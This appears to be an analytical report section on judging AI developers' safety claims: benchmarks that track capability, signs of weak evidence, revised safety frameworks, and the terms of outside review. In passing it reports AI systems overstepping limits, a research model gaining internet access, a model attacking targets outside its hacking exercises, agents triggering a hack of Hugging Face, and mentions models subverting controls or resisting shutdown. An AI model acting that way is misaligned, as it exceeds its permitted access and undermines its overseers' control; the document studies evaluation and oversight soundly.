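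Measurements also become very imprecise near the top of a test's range. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged METR's set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for the strongest models of the time more precise. Soon afterwards, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, that result could not have shown whether the model was above or below it.

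### Safety scores that follow general ability

If a safety test mostly measures general ability, more capable models will look safer, and a developer can present ordinary progress as safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many safety benchmarks had this problem. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single dimension along which the models' scores differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as a capability score. Finally, they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

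For comparison, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815, and that the general AI benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions used to measure alignment with human preferences, correlated with capability at 0.787, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, at 0.621. By this measure, MT-Bench tested capability as much as the general benchmarks did. Its scores also correlated at 0.798 with the computing power used in training, so a developer could have raised its alignment score just by training a bigger model.

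These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were always open to a fair objection. A model that makes fewer mistakes causes fewer accidents, so a safety score can rise with capability and still measure something useful. The correlation only undermines the developer's claim to have achieved more than ordinary progress. The 26 models also ranged from very small to large, which makes a strong correlation easier to find than it would be among a few leading models.

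Wang and colleagues later ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. On R-Judge, in which a model decides whether a recorded session was unsafe, the correlation with capability depended on how they scored the answers. A measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe sessions had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general-knowledge exam, while the share of safe sessions that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

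R-Judge's official score, F1, had a worse problem, because it rewarded answering "unsafe" every time. F1 combines the share of unsafe sessions a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and gives no direct credit for recognising a safe session. If a share π of the sessions is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π ÷ (1 + π). When π is 0.527, the program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues could score.

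The benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising safe sessions on R-Judge. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that attempts the task and fails can score as well as one that refuses.

Other researchers have tried to separate models that choose not to cause harm from models that are unable to. For agents that operate a phone, *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found that general skill had a correlation of 0.906 with taking any relevant action at a risky moment, but only 0.239 with choosing the safe action. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same general score, 53.0% and 52.8%. When they acted, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. Eight models are too few for a precise correlation, but a gap that wide between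 two similarly skilled models is hard to explain by capability.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026) separates good behaviour from incompetence by pairing each of its 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin. In one risky task, the agent should not merge new code because a required check has failed, while in the twin the check has passed. A risky task counts towards a model's safety score only if the model completes the twin in all four attempts. This doubles the amount of testing, but it prevents a developer from presenting a model's incompetence as good behaviour.

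### Signs of a weak warrant

If a safety claim has a weak warrant, the test results give readers little reason to believe it, though the claim may still be true. Readers can find several signs of a weak warrant in the published documents alone.

- **No score would have changed the verdict.** In 2025 OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges. Its Deep Research model had solved 70% of them, and Stein-Perlman could find no statement of what would have been sufficient.
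- **A test changes its job between reports.** When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it considered its LAB-Bench biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For Claude 4, as Stein-Perlman noticed, it reported that its models were below the test's threshold and left out the earlier warning.
- **The testing gets lighter without a reason.** Anthropic once planned to give models ten attempts at each AI research task, and explained why that was the better measure. It later gave them one.
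- **A zero comes without a denominator.** The reader needs the number of trials and the number of distinct situations, and the second is usually harder to find.
- **The evidence is a comparison with another model.** Somebody has to have tested the other model and found it safe by a good margin.
- **Doubts run in one direction.** The developer looks for flaws in the tests behind its alarming scores but not in those behind its reassuring ones.

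## What limits the testing and the wording

Some gaps in a safety report have innocent explanations, such as a tester running out of time or a developer withholding a figure that would help attackers. Other gaps mainly spare the company trouble. Developers seldom say which kind a gap is, so readers have to judge from the signs each constraint leaves in the text and from the few accounts insiders have given of their work.

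### Deadlines, money and secrets

Release dates are the most visible limit on testing and reporting. Testers may have used an earlier version of the model, an investigation may still be open at publication, or the report may come out after the product, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra and drew a suitably weak conclusion. Short testing does no harm if the claim is limited to what the testing supports. But the developer chooses the release date, so a deadline can explain thin evidence but doesn't excuse a confident claim.

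Because testing is expensive, some tests are small, with only five biologists in an exercise or one attempt per task. A shortage of experts is a better excuse for this than a shortage of computing time, at least for a company that trains the largest models. Some studies also take too long to be useful. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

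Developers usually leave out details about training to protect trade secrets. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI omitted the model's size, hardware, training computation and data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It did not specify which reason applied to which omission. Neither reason would justify leaving out the number of trials in a safety test or the score that would have changed the verdict, since those facts would be of little use to a rival or an attacker.

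Security is a good reason to withhold some results, such as the prompts that got past a biology filter, because they would help attackers. The number of prompts that testers tried, and how many worked, would help attackers far less, so a developer that also withholds these counts is applying the reason too broadly. Anthropic lists public safety, privacy, legal compliance and intellectual property as possible grounds for redacting its risk reports. Redactions for public safety and privacy mainly protect people outside the company, whereas those for intellectual property mainly protect the company. Developers can sometimes redact outside reviews too.

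Legal advice is the hardest constraint for outsiders to see. A company's statements can be used against it in court, so a lawyer would suggest phrases such as "we believe" and "we have not found evidence", but a careful scientist would also write them. Lawyers may remove claims that the tests don't support, which improves a report, or bad results, which damages it. Outsiders see only the final text, so they can't tell what was removed.

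### What 186 release reports contained

The most detailed evidence on what developers leave out concerns the social effects of AI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources. Outsiders wrote 211 of the later sources and developers wrote 17. The other 20 combined a developer's results for its own model with results for other companies' models.

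Sixteen volunteers scored these documents on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A document scored 0 on a topic if it reported nothing and 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. A concrete result without enough explanation of the method scored 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret scored 3. For environmental impact and financial costs, a developer could score 1 just by giving technical details that would let someone estimate them. Two volunteers independently scored 390 of the items, agreeing exactly on 85.4% and within one point on 96.2%.

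Developers' own reporting scored 0.77 on average and outsiders' scored 2.64. Reuel and colleagues then used a statistical model that adjusted for the developer, its country and region, the type of organisation, the year and whether the AI model was open. On six of the seven topics, a developer's odds of getting a higher score were about 9 to 105 times lower than an outsider's. No outsider had covered the seventh topic, labour.

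The averages exaggerate how badly developers describe the tests they do report. Reuel and colleagues found most of the outside sources by searching for work on each topic, so outside sources rarely scored 0, while a developer scored 0 for every topic it skipped. Of the 186 release reports, 125 contained nothing on bias. The other 61 averaged about 2.1, judging by the study's quarterly figures. Most of the gap on bias therefore comes from reports that left the topic out. Developers also reported nothing on labour in 92% of reports, on privacy in 83%, and on sensitive content, the topic they covered most often, in 50%.

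Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply. The nine models released in the second and third quarters of 2022 had an average score of about 2.1, and the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same developer, which new companies with sparse reports would not explain. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its models up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. Google's and Anthropic's reporting also declined. Across the industry, the trend in bias reporting was less steady, with an average of 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third.

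Some results came out long after the model did. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after its release, by which time customers had already chosen it.

To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who built or evaluated models. Five worked at companies, two at non-profit developers, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. One company employee said that bias got reasonable consideration but that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same employee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies would rather report nothing than look bad.

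Other reasons were practical. One interviewee said that most of the topics had no meaningful evaluations, and that designing new ones took an enormous amount of time. Another thought sensitive content got more attention because it is easier to define and measure. An academic added that companies worry about toxic output because it embarrasses them, and that bias and unequal performance are less likely to do so.

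The interviewers recruited through their own contacts and showed people charts of the missing reports before asking for reasons, so the interviewees were explaining a pattern they had just seen. Some may have been guessing about other companies. Even so, employees have little to gain from saying that their industry plays down bias. The history of environmental reporting supports their account, since a company that used to publish its emissions can't say it stopped because it lacked methods. That excuse is more believable for privacy and labour, which developers have rarely measured well. Reuel and colleagues recommend legal protection for companies that report in good faith, which would show how much of the missing reporting is due to fear of lawsuits.

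The figures don't cover how well developers report tests for weapons or hacking, because Reuel and colleagues excluded those. The reasons behind the figures may still apply to those tests. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and there seems to be no comparable pressure to report emissions or moderators' pay. If companies mostly report what the law or the market requires, they would write long chapters on biology and nothing on labour.

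### What model cards leave out

Analyses of model cards from 2025 and 2026 found similar gaps, although what counts as a gap depends on the checklist. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 requirements drawn from ethical guidelines and other documents. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, training or results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. None explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time. Five of the cards came from a set that earlier researchers had praised, so typical cards may be worse.

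Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used language models to search for public documents on 50 models and score how complete the documents were. Together, the 50 models lost 148 of 200 possible points on deception, 124 of 200 on hallucination (stating false things as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored highest, with about 80% of the available points overall.

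In Reuel and colleagues' study, xAI scored 0 on every topic. The two studies looked at different models, and Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their points to safety tests and critical risks such as weapons, while Reuel and colleagues gave no credit for tests of that kind. A developer can truthfully cite a high transparency score without having published anything about emissions or labour. Mamirov and colleagues also blame cost, competition, trade secrets and poor coordination between engineers, safety staff and communications staff, but did not test these explanations.

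Model cards matter more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't supervise their use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on the website Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had some safety information, but only 106 had a policy on acceptable use. The number of safety-related words in a card depended mostly on who made the model and had almost no relation to its popularity. Word counts overstate the evidence, since a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" would add to the count without reporting a test.

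### How companies revise their frameworks

A company can also change the rules it reports against. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer quotes the policy's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but the timing made it easier for Anthropic to say it had complied.

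Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. It gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that meeting RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible".

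Company representatives also spoke about competition. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member wanted to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. It turned some future requirements, including a high level of protection for model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals on which it would grade itself. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still thought Anthropic had broken its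 word.

Anthropic was candid that its thresholds were ambiguous, which is a good reason to rewrite them. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more need of one. The argument from competition depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped. If less careful companies simply took its place, a pause would achieve little and might make things worse. But every developer can say the same about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic could have made its 2023 commitment conditional on what competitors did, but instead it removed the commitment when keeping it had started to look harmful to the company.

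OpenAI's first draft of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, rated models from low to critical in four areas and allowed a release only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower. In April 2025 the company dropped the low and medium levels and kept High and Critical. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and into its rules on use, and said it wanted a sharper focus on severe risks and clearer guidance. The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it tightened its process by adding safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff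 use to release.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels for each threshold, and wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and an approach to models that might resist correction or shutdown. It also extended safety case reviews to some large internal uses. Google attributed these changes to its experience with earlier versions and to evolving practice in the field. The changes mostly widened the framework, which suggests that developers can revise their frameworks without weakening them.

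All three companies have now made at least some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. When a company claims to have followed its policy, a reader therefore needs to check the version in force at the time. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Comparing versions also shows whether the company moved a threshold before or after its model got close to it, and a change made well in advance is easier to defend.

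### The people who write the reports

Staff who write safety reports depend on the company for their salary and on other teams for their information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune in 2024 that people at the company who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI faced a "chilling effect". He said communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

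David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. On 3 October 2026 he announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned because the company's culture was broken. OpenAI relied on what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson wrote that as the company "sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take the care he thought necessary.

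In an NPR interview that WBOI published as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this approach had worked well for chatbots. But he said systems that act in the world need redundancy, as in aviation, where a mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash. His essay called on AI companies to use other industries' safety expertise and to develop new science before building significantly more capable models. In the extracts Mint published in *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

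OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint also reports that the company said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. OpenAI had some evidence for its reply, having paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

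That pause shows that safety findings can stop work at OpenAI. It doesn't resolve Robinson's complaint about the pace between launches, when his team would have been writing its reports. His testimony is strong evidence that someone in his position thought the care inadequate, but much weaker evidence that any particular report was wrong, since he criticised the company's culture and speed. His doubts also fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, since he worked close to the evidence.

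Other safety staff have left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and two other senior figures. The Next Web counts three safety teams that OpenAI disbanded between 2024 and 2026, including one to which it had pledged 20% of its computing power. Turnover makes it harder to keep track of why an earlier report treated a result as worrying, so a new author may not know which warning to repeat. However, people leave companies for many reasons, and a reorganisation can bring safety staff closer to decisions.

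### The funding effect

Medicine has better evidence on what happens when the maker of a product pays for its tests. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed this evidence in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that each compared groups of drug or device studies with different sponsors. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on effectiveness and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, a difference known as the funding effect. If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

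The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and they were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the difference. A company can run a trial flawlessly and still compare its drug with a weak rival, or leave an unwelcome trial unpublished. Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies, so some of the bias seems to come in during the write-up.

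AI developers have the same opportunities as drug companies to influence their results, and they face fewer obstacles. Drug companies usually have to register a trial in advance and show regulators the data. An AI developer can choose the task, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and then write the summary. Anthropic's RE-Bench score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 was less than half of METR's, which fits the pattern, although the two set-ups differed.

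The effect may not be the same size for AI, because nobody has compared enough pairs of developers' and outsiders' tests of the same models to calculate a similar ratio. Reuel and colleagues measured how detailed reports were, not whether their conclusions were favourable. The direction of the bias is also less certain. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to work, but an AI developer may want a low hacking score to support its safety claim and a high one to impress customers who buy security software. A reader can still apply the main lesson by asking how someone who wanted the opposite result would have designed the test.

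### Getting used to warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different kind of failure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. According to the design, the gas should never have damaged the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated and decided the margin of safety was sufficient, and the flights continued. Each time the damage recurred or got a little worse, they found a reason to accept it.

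Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. In her account, the staff followed their procedures, and schedule pressure had shaped what everyone regarded as reasonable. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers reversed the advice.

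The closest parallel in AI is a developer that accepts a slightly more worrying result with each release. A monitor misses a little more, or an expert panel rates the model a little higher, and the previous model's score becomes the new standard of comparison. Anthropic's argument that Opus 5 added little risk beyond Fable 5 had this form, and a developer could easily repeat it for several models in a row. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is a poor example, because the company made it openly and gave its reasons, while Vaughan was describing changes that the people involved hardly noticed.

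Her idea is also easy to misuse. Engineers accept many anomalies that turn out to be harmless, and after an accident, every one of them looks like a warning. A fairer test is to find which results a developer said in advance would be unacceptable, then check whether it later got one of those results and called it acceptable. AI developers make this possible when they publish pass marks before testing. The shuttle booster's design had in effect set a pass mark, because it did not allow for any damage to the rings.

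Challenger also shows why a report should include clean results along with alarming ones. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that seven earlier flights had heat damage to the O-rings, at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit. Those seven alone showed no clear link between damage and cold. The link became plain when the commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 or above.

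## Outside review and the terms on which it is done

A developer that designs, runs and writes up its own tests can ask outsiders to check the work. The developer usually chooses the reviewers, decides what they can see and how long they have, and often reads their report before anyone else does. Two reviews that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different levels of trust, so a reader needs to know these terms before relying on either.

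According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows unpublished material to outside reviewers, who publish their evidence and conclusions. The public still has to trust the reviewers about anything they can't disclose.

### Who chooses and pays

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026 that no law required developers to undergo outside evaluation. Developers therefore choose their own reviewers and can stop inviting them. In its current policy, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" public external review of its risk reports.

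Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how evaluations go wrong, hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. In mid-September it announced that its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company, would be the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. Accenture is large enough to survive losing that deal, so the arrangement may satisfy Anthropic's rule. But if an Accenture team reported problems with Claude, it would be harder for their colleagues to sell it.

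In November, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside groups, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is a poor check on OpenAI's claims.

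OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors decline payment, and payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but a paid assessor may still hope for more work.

Some reviewers do not accept payment from the developers whose models they review. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that is also taking part in the November pilots, accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and a workspace. METR does not take payment from AI companies either. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can risk displeasing a developer, but it still needs access to developers' models. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased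 models, and its use of products without paying the full computing cost, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with the companies.

Bloor's symmetry rule applies to reviewers as well. A nonprofit that raises money to study the dangers of AI has a reason to find some, just as a consultancy has a reason to find few. A finding is therefore more persuasive when it goes against the reviewer's interest, as when a group known for warning about AI finds no danger.

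In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors disclose financial ties and that people moving between a developer and an auditor wait before starting. They also propose standard terms, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying auditors. The payment changes are the hardest to arrange because someone other than the developer would have to provide the money.

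Government institutes partly solve the payment problem, since taxpayers fund them. OpenAI's system card for Astra even included the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the model had gone after targets outside its hacking exercises. But the institutes still test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American and British institutes and reported findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

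### What the reviewer can see

In the simplest arrangement, a developer lets outsiders test a model shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. For GPT-5, it gave some groups versions with fewer safeguards and let several read the model's reasoning. Testers with this kind of access can measure what a model does but can't check how the company reached its conclusions.

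OpenAI arranged a different kind of review for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. The company had trained the models further to see how dangerous an attacker could make them, an experiment few outsiders have the equipment to repeat. So it shared its methods and results with outside assessors for several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the experiment in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The assessors could find weaknesses in the method, but they depended on OpenAI for the results.

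Anthropic now gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, which Reuters described in October 2026. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations, such as SecureBio's current review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Those in the second tier receive more information. In the third tier, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

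These exclusions matter more for some claims than for others. Without reading customers' conversations, METR can probably judge whether Anthropic monitors its internal agents, but it would be harder to judge how often customers get round the safeguards. Since lawyers advise on the wording of risk reports, the ban on privileged material could also keep METR from learning why a sentence changed between drafts.

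Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics found the November pilots much more limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

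Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will review a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, along with transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and can run some of its own tests on a handful of models. It can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a narrower task than METR had proposed.

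Apollo Research will place six researchers at OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the data would look bad. The promise is useful but hard to enforce, because Apollo may not know what the withheld data contain.

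The records of one training run may be enough to check a claim about how the model behaved in it, but the evidence for whether the company followed its own policy is in messages, meetings and staff memories. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

Staff also have to feel able to talk to outside assessors. Before the pilots began, OpenAI fired three safety employees. One was Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside groups that had investigated an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired the three for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. The firings may have been justified, but employees who saw them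 are likely to be more careful about what they tell the next assessor.

### How long the reviewer has

SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days before release and got four. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

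A short review can find a serious problem, since one confirmed failure is enough, but if it finds none, that is weak evidence that none exists. Apollo had only three days with Astra but will have four months for its November pilot. Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, and plans a longer assessment in 2027.

The time outside reviewers are given can affect how much evidence they see. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but needed six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to write their report from incomplete data.

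### Who controls publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* then reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and were still doing so on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure discussed was having company employees watch the embedded teams. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed.

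Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and that it lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

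Reuters relied on two unnamed people, but the companies' own documents make its report easy to believe. Anthropic's first tier requires the company's approval before publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required OpenAI's written approval of any publication arising from the work. They also made the assessor's results and the contract's terms confidential. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts, since an assessor bound by those terms could not have disclosed them without permission.

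The arrangements now in use differ mainly in what a reviewer can do when the company objects.

| Arrangement | What the company controls | What the reviewer can tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Approves any publication in writing | Whatever OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Approves publication | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | Redacts | Its conclusions, and objections to redactions |
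| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Makes narrowly defined redactions | Its findings, and objections to redactions that don't reveal the hidden text |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Requests redactions, and must confirm what staff have said unless Apollo can establish it independently | Its conclusions, any refusal to confirm, and the effect of redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Requests redactions, and bars results on internal-only models | Its findings on released models, refused access requests, and restrictions that affected its conclusions |

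A veto over publication does more damage than a redaction because the public may never learn that a review took place. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, seven favourable and three critical, and publishes only the favourable ones. Readers see no criticism, even though each published review may be honest. Unpublished drug trials create the same problem. A right to approve reports can also affect the published ones, because reviewers know what the company is likely to approve.

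Redactions can remove the reasons for a published conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wrote that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk in a later investigation at Anthropic had been redacted. A reviewer's right to object helps readers learn that something important is missing, but they still can't judge the quality of the missing evidence.

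Apollo's rule about staff conversations helps both Apollo and OpenAI by preventing Apollo from publishing gossip as fact. But Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what an employee said to get it confirmed, and OpenAI might then guess who said it.

The bar on internal-only models is a bigger restriction, because developers' strongest models are often unreleased. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's overseers could act on a problem the public never hears about.

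METR published its proposed terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their arrangement. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had already signed a letter that also asked for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to these requests on publication. Reuters' account doesn't make clear whether METR can interview staff in private.

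Some of the pressure on outside reviewers doesn't come from a contract. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

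### Reading the reviewer's disclosures

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Five days earlier, Anthropic had said that it could not veto METR's findings under their new embedded arrangement. That promise may not cover the review, which concerns a report written before the arrangement began. Terms apply to each piece of work separately, so an organisation can review a document under one set of terms while its embedded staff work under another.

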